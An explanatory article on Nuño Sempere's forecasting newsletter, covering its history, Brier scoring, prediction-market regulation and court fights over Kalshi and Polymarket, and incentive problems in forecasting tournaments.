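# Nuño Sempere's Forecasting Newsletter

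## What the newsletter is, who writes it and how it has changed

The Forecasting Newsletter is a digest of news about prediction markets, forecasting platforms and forecasting research. The Spanish forecaster Nuño Sempere has written it since 2020, monthly for most of the first three years and less regularly since. Readers get it by email through the publishing service Substack, where it is now called *Forecasting*. Sempere has also posted issues to the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and to LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI. *Forecasting Newsletter*, Pablo's topic entry on the forum, describes its focus as experimental forecasting by human judgement, in which people estimate the chance of an election result, an epidemic or a war without a long run of past data to settle the question.

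### Forecasts, scores and markets

In *Forecasting newsletter for August 2024* (2024), Sempere reported that Sentinel, a team he runs, had put a 60% chance on the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring mpox, then often called monkeypox, an international public health emergency. This is a probability forecast, a number from 0% to 100% for an event worded precisely enough to check later. The WHO made the declaration that August.

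The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Sentinel's 60% forecast scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and a 30% forecast 0.49. If the WHO had held back, the 60% forecast would have scored 0.36 and the 30% forecast 0.09. Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 by saying so, but 0.28 by exaggerating to 80%.

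Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so judging it takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 60% chance, about sixty should happen. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If half of all events in some class occur, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who can sort the same events into groups that occur 90% and 10% of the time, and forecasts those probabilities, scores 0.09.

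Sites such as Metaculus ask people for probabilities directly and score them, with no money at stake. A prediction market derives a probability from trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the WHO makes the declaration and nothing otherwise, and sells for 60 cents. That price implies a probability of 60%. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, and their buying pushes the price up. How far the price moves depends on liquidity, the money available to trade against.

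Forecasts are scored and bets paid out only after resolution, the decision on whether the event happened, which can be contentious. In the same August issue, Sempere noted that Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, had first resolved its market on Venezuela's election in favour of Nicolás Maduro. After a dispute, it resolved the market in favour of Maduro's opponent.

Sempere called the mpox forecast a "medium-sized win" because it had beaten Metaculus. That is weak evidence of skill. On a single question, whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability scores better, whether through insight or luck.

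### Sempere's other work

Sempere dropped out of a course in mathematics and philosophy. According to his LessWrong profile, NunoSempere, he started forecasting on two competition sites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. He later worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small organisation that develops methods and software for estimating uncertain quantities. The newsletter takes up a few lines of *Forecasting*, his list of his work in the field. Most of the rest is research, including pieces on bad incentives in forecasting competitions and on prediction markets inside companies.

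At the institute he programmed Metaforecast, a search tool that collects predictions from many platforms so that users can search a topic and compare probabilities side by side. His work on the tool and his work on the newsletter informed each other. Sempere estimated the quality of the predictions, and in spring 2022 he lowered his estimate for Polymarket's because its rewards seemed to encourage people to trade back and forth just to raise volume. He soon added a note that this was apparently not the case. Metaforecast then had about 15,000 views a month. By 2026 he was calling it his "old" project and hoping that someone else would build a better one.

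His standing as a forecaster comes mostly from Samotsvety, a forecasting group. Samotsvety won CSET-Foretell (later renamed INFER), a competition that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, set up to inform policy on new technologies. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that it won "by an absolutely obscene margin", and its relative Brier score was around twice as good as the next-best team's. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* also gives members' individual records. On Good Judgment Open, for example, Jonathan Mann had a Brier score of 0.156 where the median was 0.246, a ratio of 0.63. (That site adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles both scores but doesn't change the ratio.) The group chose which results to display, but they come from public platforms with many competitors, so they are much stronger evidence of skill than one mpox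 forecast.

Sempere started Sentinel, the newer venture, with the profits of his consultancy, Shapley Maximizers, and Rai Sur joined him as a cofounder in 2024. That summer, Sempere described it as two teams, one to see catastrophes coming a little in advance and the other to react to them. Sentinel now says it parses millions of news pieces for warning signs of global catastrophe and discusses them with forecasters. In an early 2026 essay, *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Sempere wrote that the team also went through 20,000 to 40,000 Reddit forums and hundreds of Twitter accounts each week. Sentinel raised $500,000 in 2025.

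Subscribers get a weekly brief that includes numerical forecasts. Before Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Alaska in August 2025, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 27% chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine by 1 October, with individual estimates from 15% to 40%. After the meeting they gave 9%, with a range of 2% to 30%. The ranges show readers how much the forecasters disagree.

### The make-up of an issue

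The *Forecasting Newsletter* for May 2020, one of the first, covered forecasting platforms one by one. Augur, a decentralised prediction market, appeared near the top, followed by a market for coronavirus information and then CSET-Foretell, which was looking for unpaid volunteers. The issue also had separate entries for Good Judgment, Metaculus, the political market PredictIt and others. Sempere marked two projects he was involved in with "c.o.i", for conflict of interest: Epidemic Forecasting, which advised governments during the pandemic, and the forecasting site Foretold.

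Press coverage followed the platforms, then blog posts, podcasts and papers, and then a section of "negative examples", forecasting failures that he had found useful for seeing his own mistakes. The last part, "Long Content", held older finds that he thought would stay relevant for years. One was an experiment in which eight expert horse-race handicappers chose 5, 10, 20 or 40 of 88 facts about past performance to use. On average, they were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5, though their confidence kept rising as they got more facts. In a note at the end, he promised that every link would be added automatically to the Internet Archive, in case the original page disappeared.

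Much of this early issue invited readers to take part. Sempere listed PredictIt's questions first and the market's probabilities further down, so that readers could write down their own estimates before comparing. He also complained, as a participant, about Replication Markets, which paid volunteers to predict whether published studies would hold up. Its first round scored forecasters against what other participants would later predict rather than against the truth. Sempere objected that a forecaster with private information could lose by improving the group's estimate.

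The format tightened within a year. The April 2021 issue, *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021), opens with three highlights and an index, and links to the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum. During 2025, Sempere began to lead with his own view of the month. *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* (2025) starts under the heading "What feels most alive to me this month", and the December issue, *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), with an editorial.

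In that editorial, Sempere wrote that philanthropic grants for forecasting projects take months to arrive, whereas the weekly competitions that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi run for developers give an answer in days. But those competitions favour tools that are valuable to the two companies. He wanted a standing hackathon that would give any promising public project about $10,000 a year, within a week of its application. He also described what he calls the "Cassandra problem", which is that accurate predictions do not matter unless they are made in a context where somebody uses them.

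The digest then follows in four sections: platforms, odds and ends, research, and "Lawfare", which covers court cases and regulators. Sempere has dropped the exercises for readers, the negative examples and the section for older finds. Many links still have an "(a)" beside them that leads to an archived copy. He no longer tags conflicts of interest; he introduces Sentinel as "my own group" and leaves readers to infer the conflict. The 2020 issue is better for learning forecasting than the 2025 issue, which better suits readers who already follow the field and want Sempere's view of it.

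### From 2020 to 2026

Sempere began the newsletter as an experiment. In May 2020 he promised only "at least four more iterations", but he went on to publish roughly monthly for two years. The pace had slowed by the end of 2022, when one issue covered two months. At the end of that issue, *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*, Sempere asked readers whether he should publish monthly or every two months. He wrote that he was becoming more ambivalent about continuing as he valued his time more highly. He asked readers who cared about the newsletter to take out a paid subscription, partly as a signal to him, and complained that only "a pitiful 1.6%" of subscribers had done so.

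Sempere does not seem to have planned the November–December issue as his last, since in it he promises more on the collapse of the FTX Foundation, a large funder of forecasting, "in the next edition". No edition followed that winter. *In 2023*, an index of his blog posts up to August of that year, dates the issue 7 January and lists no newsletter after it. On his LessWrong profile, he writes that he stopped "as the value of my time rose".

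The earliest issue known to have come out after the break is the one for June 2024, *Forecasting newsletter* (2024), which Sempere was writing on 9 July. It doesn't announce a return, so another issue may have come out shortly before it. In it he said that paid subscriptions had been off "for a while" and that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the money of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for the newsletter, a cost readers had declined to cover eighteen months earlier. He said the newsletter was something the funder could easily understand, and that the money freed him for work he thought more valuable, such as Sentinel.

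Such sponsorship is awkward for a writer who reports on his sponsor. It did not stop Sempere from criticising funders. The disclosure came directly after a passage criticising Moskovitz's approach to giving, and in the December 2025 issue he complained that grantmakers had not written up their strategy. But he suggested that the money had constrained him somewhat. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (April 2026), he wrote that he felt "a bit more free to speak now" because the grant would not be renewed. The foundation, by then called Coefficient Giving, had closed its forecasting programme the month before. He put his comments on the programme behind a paywall and again asked for paid subscriptions as a "market signal" while he decided whether to continue.

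One more issue followed, around May 2026, for paying subscribers only. Its title mentions "Vignettes from my life", "romance math" and cheap Chinese watches, which are not the usual subjects of a digest of forecasting platforms. Reletter's *Forecasting*, a page in a directory of newsletters, listed no later issue in late November 2026. It counted 64 issues and still classed the newsletter as active and monthly. The directory may have missed an issue, and Sempere has come back from a longer silence before. But the six-month gap looks more like a second stop than a delay, because it follows a plea for subscriptions, and the newsletter also stopped after his first such plea.

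### Readers and influence

The newsletter passed 1,000 subscribers in April 2022, after one of Spain's most-read newspapers mentioned it. By December 2025 Sempere put the readership at "a few thousand". Reletter gives the number of paid subscribers only as "tens". It is hard to tell what share of the forecasting community reads the newsletter, because Sempere estimates that community at anywhere from 5,000 to 100,000 people. Three thousand readers would be 60% of the lower figure and 3% of the upper one.

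Reposts added fewer readers than one might expect. On LessWrong, the regular issues from September 2021 to March 2022 drew between 13 and 36 points, the site's measure of net votes, and at most five comments each. An April Fool's issue dated 2222 drew 83 points. Two issues from early 2025 drew 13 and 8 points and no comments, while four of Sentinel's weekly briefs that spring drew between 13 and 59 points. Votes are a poor measure of readership, but these are consistent with what Sempere has said about distribution in general. He reported that one of his posts had 169 views on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared with 3,000 on Substack and 31,000 on Twitter.

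Sempere came to believe that readers valued his opinions more than the facts he compiled, and Reletter's reaction counts give this some support. The essay on AI resilience had 30 reactions and the opinionated April 2026 issue had 22, while the November and December 2025 digests had 12 and 11.

Some of the recognition that might seem to be for the newsletter was for Sempere's other work. In December 2021 Scott Alexander gave him $10,000 through the grants programme of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, for Metaforecast and a Twitter bot that would record and settle people's predictions. The announcement mentions the newsletter only as a biographical detail. An index of the blog lists five later posts under *Nuño Sempere*. Three are lists of reader meetups, one thanks him and Sentinel for help with an article on bird flu, and one cites his forecast in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company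 Anthropic. The Spanish press coverage of 2022 may also have owed more to Samotsvety than to the newsletter, since Spanish papers had reported Samotsvety's estimate of the risk of nuclear war around the same time.

Sempere has funded projects on a small scale. He helped give out $10,000 in forecasting micro-grants, which Alexander advertised in *Open Thread 211*, and later had $50,000 to give out through the funding site Manifund. This influence is also his own rather than the newsletter's, although years of surveying small projects for it must have helped him choose which to fund.

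The newsletter itself can offer a project attention. In August 2024 Sempere printed the time and place of a forecasting meetup that David Glidden and Pratik Chougule were starting in Washington, and by February 2025 the "forecasting meetup network" was the headline of an issue. It is unknown how many people came because of him. In the December 2025 issue he listed the network, the news site adj.news and The Base Rate Times among the projects he had highlighted, and judged the early boost useful but "insufficient". He imagined sending 2,000 readers at once to try a new tool and complain about it.

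By the following April, Sempere thought such attention might matter because a project's success depends partly on how many people expect it to succeed, so enthusiasm can move it from a worse equilibrium to a better one. He listed the founders he was excited about and, for most of them, suggested something readers could do, such as joining a waitlist, making an introduction or asking about the next funding round. He considered this work distinct from prediction.

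## Prediction markets and their regulation

Most of the court cases and rulings in the newsletter's "Lawfare" section involve the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives in the United States. The CFTC treats prediction-market contracts as derivatives, so a company needs either a CFTC licence or the agency's permission to do without one to sell them to Americans for real money.

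### PredictIt, Polymarket and Kalshi

In 2014, CFTC staff sent a New Zealand university a no-action letter for PredictIt, a small political market. In such a letter, staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against a named activity as long as the operator meets set conditions. PredictIt's conditions limited each contract to 5,000 traders and each trader to $850 per contract.

Within a few years journalists and academics were using PredictIt as a regular source on elections, according to The New York Times' *Forecasting the Future of Election Prediction Markets* (2022). In August 2022 the CFTC's staff withdrew the letter, saying that PredictIt had broken the letter's terms, and told PredictIt to close by February 2023. In *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*, Sempere wrote that PredictIt "nears its probable demise". But PredictIt sued, an appeals court kept it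 open, and in 2025 it obtained a full exchange licence.

Polymarket began in 2020 without a licence or no-action letter from the CFTC. In 2022 it settled with the agency and agreed to block Americans. Roberts (2025), in *Investors are betting big on ‘prediction markets’ Kalshi and Polymarket*, found ample evidence that Americans kept betting by using software that hid their location and that the company deliberately ignored this, which Polymarket disputed. After the 2024 election, federal agents raided its founder's home, but prosecutors dropped the investigation months later without bringing charges. Polymarket then bought a company that would let it legally return to the United States. In late 2025 the CFTC allowed Americans to use Polymarket through brokers.

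In 2020, before Kalshi opened, the CFTC licensed it as a designated contract market, an exchange that can list derivatives for the public. In August 2024 the agency also licensed it as a clearing organisation, which holds traders' money and pays the winners, so Kalshi no longer needed an outside firm to do this.

### Did regulators pick a winner?

In *Forecasting newsletter for August 2024*, Sempere warned that he was "not super into the weeds", but thought Kalshi had convinced regulators that experimental financial products need heavyweight licences, and had then acquired those licences. This made most of its competitors illegal or ambiguously legal, but it also connected prediction markets to the wider financial system, which he considered a benefit. He thought regulators had been inattentive and had ended up "picking a winner". He would have preferred them to use no-action letters and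 exemptions for small markets, and to publish a path for successful experiments to add safeguards as they grew.

PredictIt's history supports part of this. The CFTC's staff withdrew PredictIt's no-action letter while a fully licensed competitor was asking to list election contracts. But Sempere's alternative has a similar weakness, because staff who can easily grant a letter can also withdraw it, so his published path would help only if regulators were bound to follow it.

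The claim about a winner has held up less well. The CFTC spent two years fighting Kalshi over election contracts, the product Kalshi most wanted to sell, so the company was hardly a favourite. Licences also didn't determine who drew the most attention. In August 2024 Polymarket, still officially closed to Americans, had $100 million in open contracts, and Sempere thought it probably had the busiest market on the presidential election. By December 2025 Polymarket had returned to the US, Robinhood had bought an exchange, and new entrants included the bookmaker FanDuel and President Trump's Truth Social. Rich companies can pay to get past heavy licensing requirements, but these remain a serious obstacle for the small experiments that Sempere wanted to protect.

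Augur also suggests that the law was only part of the story. It ran on the Ethereum blockchain after its developers had given up central control, so it did not depend on a licence. They had raised $5.3 million and released several versions. Sempere described it as awkward to use and, by 2022, less convenient than Polymarket. When he checked in August 2024, its website had been down for over a month before he noticed. (By April 2025 he was reporting that Augur was back.)

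### The case against election contracts

A 2010 law lets the CFTC prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2023 the agency used this power to refuse Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. It reasoned that betting on elections was gaming and that many states outlawed it. It also argued that businesses could not make much use of the contracts as insurance, because the economic effects of an election are too hard to predict. Finally, it argued that trading might give people a financial motive to spread false information or interfere with a vote, and that the CFTC would then have to police elections, which it was not equipped to do.

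In May 2024 the CFTC proposed to ban all election contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress wrote in support. They feared that billionaires would bet on a race while funding one of the candidates, that campaign insiders would profit from private information, and that voters would begin to think of their bets instead of their convictions. Sempere mentioned their letter in one line, without giving their reasons. He called a reply from the Coalition for Political Forecasting thoughtful and recommended it to future advocates. He also reported that Blanche Lincoln, a former senator whose remarks the CFTC was citing in support of the ban, had rejected the agency's interpretation of them.

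In an early 2026 *Mantic Monday* column on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want the information, because it makes prices more accurate. That argument does not address a donor who can both bet on a result and pay to bring it about.

In September 2024 a federal judge settled the matter on narrower grounds, ruling that Kalshi's election contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so the CFTC had no power to review whether they served the public interest. Kalshi opened election markets within weeks. The CFTC appealed but dropped the case under the new Trump administration, as Sempere reported in *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025). He noted in the same issue that Trump's nominee to lead the CFTC had sat on Kalshi's board. The nomination failed, and Michael Selig became chairman.

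### From elections to sports

Kalshi moved into sports quickly in early 2025, because a licensed exchange can list a new contract without waiting for approval if it certifies to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law. Kalshi took more than $500 million in bets on that spring's college basketball tournament. By early 2026, according to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Alexander attributed the difference to regulation, saying that American officials tolerated sports betting but disliked contracts on wars, which Polymarket could list from abroad.

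In *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025*, Sempere accused Kalshi of "pushing gambling by another name" and of enabling the brokers Robinhood and Webull to do the same. He had hoped prediction markets would offer an unbiased view of the world at a time when he trusted neither established institutions nor their replacements, but he now saw the two largest markets moving towards sports and hastily written contracts on current news. In December a reader asked him whether sports bettors would drive out people with a real interest in forecasting, as speculators had driven technologists out of cryptocurrency.

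The platforms reply that they are exchanges. A bookmaker's customers bet against the house at fixed odds, whereas Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers, who can exit a position at any time. Kalshi cofounder Tarek Mansour told Roberts that the prices are accurate because they combine the views of a crowd and because people with money at stake "don't lie". One of Kalshi's investors added that event contracts are a better way to insure against a move in interest rates than trading rate-sensitive shares.

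The insurance argument is reasonable for interest rates and much weaker for basketball. The activity is still gambling, even though the mechanism is different. Betfair has matched bettors with one another for decades under British gambling law. Kalshi also has an affiliated trading firm, Kalshi Trading. When a cofounder complained about unfair allegations, Sempere answered that suspicion was natural after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that a closely linked trading firm had brought down.

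Kalshi argues that state gambling laws do not apply to its sports contracts because the contracts are "swaps", a class of derivative over which Congress gave the CFTC exclusive authority. Nevada, New Jersey and Arizona ordered it to stop. Kalshi sued Nevada and New Jersey and won early rulings against both, but in late 2025 a federal judge in Nevada changed course and ruled against it. Sempere predicted in *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* that the question would probably have to go to the Supreme Court.

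### Courts and rules in late 2026

The appeals courts have since disagreed. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, sided with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). On 28 August the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and Arizona, ruled against Kalshi, rejecting its "overly broad reading" of the federal statute (Stutz, 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Nevada to ban Kalshi and other prediction markets*). In this preliminary ruling, the judges found that Kalshi's argument was unlikely to succeed, so they declined to protect the company from Nevada's regulators while the case continued (Meggesto, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts*).

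On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case. Tupikova (2026) reported in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* that Ohio, 38 other states, the District of Columbia, the National Football League and a Californian tribe supported the request. In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two cofounders with felonies. By 9 November three appeals courts had split two to one, and the Supreme Court had three petitions before it. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, assumed that the Court would eventually rule. Sempere's prediction looks sound, though the Court has not yet confirmed it.

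Meanwhile the CFTC has been writing Kalshi's position into its rules. If a bet on a football match is a swap when Kalshi sells it, the same bet at a licensed bookmaker might be an illegal swap. In October the agency addressed this problem by excluding licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, and it proposed to include event contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*).

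On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule on the 2010 law's list of sensitive activities. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, traced the rule back to the ban proposed in 2024, which Selig withdrew in February 2026. Under the new rule, a contract "involves" an activity such as war or gaming only if an event in that activity determines the payout. Even then, the CFTC must consider the public interest before prohibiting the contract. On 3 December the CFTC had proposed limits on advertising practices, including undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and odds displayed in a bookmaker's style. It counted about $6 billion of trading in sports contracts in December 2025, from 1.55 million accounts.

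These rules give licensed exchanges much more certainty about federal law, but they do not bind the Supreme Court, which could still hold that the statute leaves sports betting to the states. Because the rules concern what licensed exchanges may list and how they may sell it, small experimental markets are not much closer to the light permission that Sempere asked for in 2024.

### Wrong settlements and who pays for them

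A trader can predict an event correctly and still lose if the platform settles the contract incorrectly. In March 2025 Polymarket settled a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States as "yes", though the apparent agreement had fallen through. Sempere wrote in the April issue that he basically did not care about the individual mistake. The market had a volume of $7 million, but volume counts the same dollar each time it changes hands. He estimated that between $700,000 and $5 million was at stake at the end, compared with the $70 million that Polymarket had raised from investors. He added that any method of settling contracts will sometimes fail, and that Polymarket's failure rate did not seem bad.

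Sempere was more worried that Polymarket did not reimburse the traders who had lost. Publishing a contract on a hot topic quickly brings the platform attention and trading, but traders bear the loss if the wording is ambiguous. The company therefore has little financial reason to write carefully. By Sempere's figures, Polymarket had raised $70 million and could have afforded the refund.

If platforms had to pay for their mistakes, someone would have to decide what counted as a mistake, and every losing trader would have a reason to claim one. Platforms also already have some incentive to be careful, because they have reputations to protect. Alexander wrote that whenever he had asked Polymarket's staff for new features, they had told him they were too busy making the rules clearer. Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, and he thought most disputes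 were honest cases of ambiguity that the platforms had handled as well as possible. He and Sempere therefore agree that failures are fairly rare. The incentive Sempere described still exists, but Alexander's evidence of the platforms' efforts suggests that it is not the only one.

Kalshi's staff settle its markets, and they have made mistakes. A reader replied to the April issue with a list of these, including counting three football clubs as out of the Champions League after only the first match of two-match ties.

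Polymarket sends disputes to the holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency. They stake their tokens on an answer, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to those on the winning side. Each voter therefore wants to vote with the majority. If voters have no better way to predict the majority's answer, the obvious choice is the true one. If someone buys many tokens to force a false result, others can profit by outvoting them. Holders also want people to trust the system, since their tokens lose value if Polymarket replaces it.

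The weakness is that the contract pays according to the vote. A "yes" contract is worth 30 cents to a trader who is certain that an event has not happened but sees a 30% chance that the voters will say it has. A trader who can also sway the vote has a further advantage, and might be willing to lose some tokens to win a larger bet. In August 2024, Sempere had the impression that on ambiguous questions people were betting on their ability to influence the vote as much as on the event.

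In Alexander's account of the minerals market, holders of "yes" contracts waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then pressed for a settlement in their favour. An employee appeared with two minutes left and recommended "no". Voters nearly always follow the company's recommendation, but they had no time to switch. The company then changed its recommendation to match the likely result, and "yes" won with 99% of the vote. Alexander considered this the only real breakdown among the disputes he reviewed.

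### Why an impossible event can trade at 4%

Even a contract that settles correctly can have a misleading price, because it ties up buyers' money until it settles. At 4% annual interest, a certain payment of $1 in a year is worth 1/1.04, or about $0.96, today. If a contract is on an event that cannot happen within the year, the "no" side will certainly pay $1, but nobody who can earn 4% elsewhere should pay more than 96 cents for it. Because "yes" and "no" together cost $1, "yes" can stay at nearly 4 cents without anyone having a reason to correct it.

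The same happens at other probabilities. If an event has a 50% chance, each side is worth about 48 cents today, so traders have no reason to move the price of "yes" while it is between 48 and 52 cents. The range of uncertainty is about 4 cents wide at any probability. That hardly matters for a close election, but it makes a yearlong market nearly useless for telling a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 3% one. With a month left, the range shrinks to about a third of a cent.

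Sempere raised the problem in April 2025 by linking to an essay by Eric Neyman on a Polymarket contract about whether Jesus Christ would return that year. "Yes" was trading at about 3%. Neyman suggested that people bought it because they expected holders of "no" to sell later to free up cash for other bets, which would push "yes" up, rather than because they believed Christ would return. An exchange can reduce the distortion by paying interest on money in open positions. Sempere had heard in 2024 that Kalshi might do this.

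On Manifold, where people bet with play money, one user noticed that prices rarely get close to 100%, even for outcomes that seem certain. A trader who borrows to bet on such outcomes profits only if the bet wins and the gain exceeds the cost of the loan. He borrowed heavily from other users and from Manifold itself, then lost the money betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. He tried to escape by getting the Canadian market settled wrongly and repaying his debts before anyone could react. Manifold soon reversed the transfers, leaving him 5 million in debt. Users had also been packaging loans into structured products, and Sempere was delighted by the result, which he compared to the crash of 2008.

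### How accurate the markets are

Despite his complaints, Sempere thinks the large markets produce useful probabilities. He credited Polymarket with anticipating Brazil's ban on Twitter in 2024. He also noted that it had become more liquid, since a single bet of £52,000 visibly moved its odds on the American election in 2020, but a bet of that size barely did four years later.

Sempere was surprised in May 2025, when Polymarket gave Robert Prevost a 0.3% chance of becoming pope minutes before he did. The market's Brier score on that contract was 0.994, almost the worst possible, but a single surprise is weak evidence that the prices were badly calibrated. There were contracts on many cardinals, and if a market gives twenty outsiders 0.3% each, one of them should win about 6% of the time. The low price does suggest that no news from the conclave had reached the traders.

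Comparisons over many questions are more informative. Brier.fyi, a site that grades forecasting platforms, compares them on questions they share. Manifold does worse on these than real-money markets like Polymarket and Kalshi, and the site gave it a D. Sempere accepted the ranking but thought the grade was unfair. Manifold is still well calibrated, and it lets him create a market on almost anything, so he wants to know whether those markets are good enough to give him a rough idea. He can't learn this from Brier.fyi's comparison, because it leaves out the questions that only Manifold has, where fewer people may be trading.

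Alexander has come to doubt that accuracy is what prediction markets lack. In January 2026 Polymarket gave a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, and he believed the number. Yet articles about the Iranian protests did not mention it, and he did not see much change in society. This is close to Sempere's Cassandra problem. Alexander also suspected that the platforms were asking the wrong questions. The ones he cared about, such as whether new housing policies will lower rents, are often slow or difficult to settle, and sports are more profitable. Interest makes slow questions even harder, because at 4% a year a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth only 68 cents today.

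## Forecasting tournaments, research and the money behind them

Most forecasting tournaments and research groups earn nothing from trading, so many depend on philanthropists, who hope that better forecasts will lead to better decisions. The coronavirus pandemic tested that hope just as Sempere began the newsletter.

### Forecasting the pandemic

In the spring of 2020 Sempere worked for Epidemic Forecasting, a group that advised governments. It also advised a vaccine company on where to hold trials with as many as 100,000 participants. Location matters because a trial can show that a vaccine works only if enough of the unvaccinated participants catch the disease. A few of the group's forecasters were Superforecasters, a title that the company Good Judgment gives to its most accurate forecasters.

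Good Judgment grew out of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team had won a forecasting competition held by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2020 Good Judgment published a dashboard of COVID forecasts, while Metaculus sent out a pandemic newsletter alongside its questions. Little money was bet on the virus. One market for coronavirus information had a total trading volume of about $26,000 at the end of May.

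That month Sempere linked to a debate about whether Good Judgment Open, Metaculus or the experts were doing best, and passed on a warning from the forecaster Linch Zhang. One Metaculus question depended on the figures available at 4 p.m. on a Sunday. Many forecasters correctly guessed that the day's update would be late, so they predicted the number that would be visible at the deadline instead of the intended one. Metaculus eventually declared the question ambiguous. If the question had counted, these forecasters could have beaten an epidemiologist who was right about the epidemic but did not consider the delay.

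Sempere's early coverage shows that governments and at least one company wanted such forecasts, but he gave no accuracy scores for them and didn't say whether the vaccine company chose better sites as a result. He quoted the superforecaster Robert de Neufville, who was not sure that his forecasts affected policy. Two years later, Sempere read a summary of a Metaculus tournament for Virginia and wished it had discussed which decisions the state's health department had changed.

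### Paying forecasters to agree

Sempere's complaints about incentives began with Replication Markets, which ran markets on whether published studies would hold up. Its opening survey rewarded people for predicting the later market price.

A forecaster might have good private reasons to give a study a 90% chance of holding up, but expect the market to settle at 40%. If the organisers score survey answers by their squared distance from the final price, the forecaster would expect a penalty of (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25 for answering 90% and no penalty for answering 40%.

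Sempere at first assumed that the survey answers would set the market's opening prices, so that honest answers would at least help later traders. A programming mistake then revealed that the organisers set the prices with a simple rule based on each study's p-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. Studies with a p-value below 0.001 opened at 80%, those below 0.01 at 40% and those below 0.05 at 30%. The survey did have a practical advantage, because its answers could be scored against a market price for every study, whereas researchers were going to repeat only some of the studies.

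### Prizes for the top few

Replication Markets paid only its top few forecasters. In a 2020 post, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, Sempere objected that trying to finish near the top is different from trying to be accurate. He and Alex Lawsen, then at a British maths school, expanded the post into a paper, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). The title borrows a term from AI safety, where "alignment" means getting a system to pursue what its designers want.

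Suppose ten people forecast an event with a true probability of 80%, and only the lowest Brier score wins a prize. Nine of them report 80%. If the tenth does too, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and she has a 10% chance of winning the tie-break. If she reports 100%, her expected score worsens to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, but she wins whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time. Reporting 81% would give her the same chance against these nine, but once her rivals think of that, each has a reason to go higher. Even reporting 79% would double her chance of winning from 10% to 20%.

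Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions in which a forecaster who knew the true odds faced 30 rivals. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she answered honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her answers. Adding questions helps because luck averages out, and after about ten questions there was much less to gain from distorting one of them. But even with 30 questions, in another simulation with 100 participants, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while members of some less accurate groups did so about 15% of the time.

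One remedy they proposed is a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that each improvement in expected accuracy raises the chance of a prize. The organisers still have to decide how many more tickets a good score should earn than an average one. If the difference is small, forecasters have little reason to work hard, and if it is large, they will start gambling again. Forecasters may also exaggerate to win a reputation, so the paper suggests keeping winners anonymous.

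### Easy questions, copied forecasts and secrets

Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. At 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which would make her average worse. Yet people often need the most help with uncertain questions. To discourage skipping, a platform can require everyone to answer every question, or it can fill in the crowd's forecast wherever someone leaves a blank.

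When a platform adds up points over many questions, forecasters are instead tempted to copy the crowd on every question. If one person says 20%, another says 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. Someone who knows nothing and reports the midpoint, 50%, gets a better score of 0.25. One of the paper's authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within months this way. Forecasters seldom update these copied forecasts, which slows the crowd's response to news.

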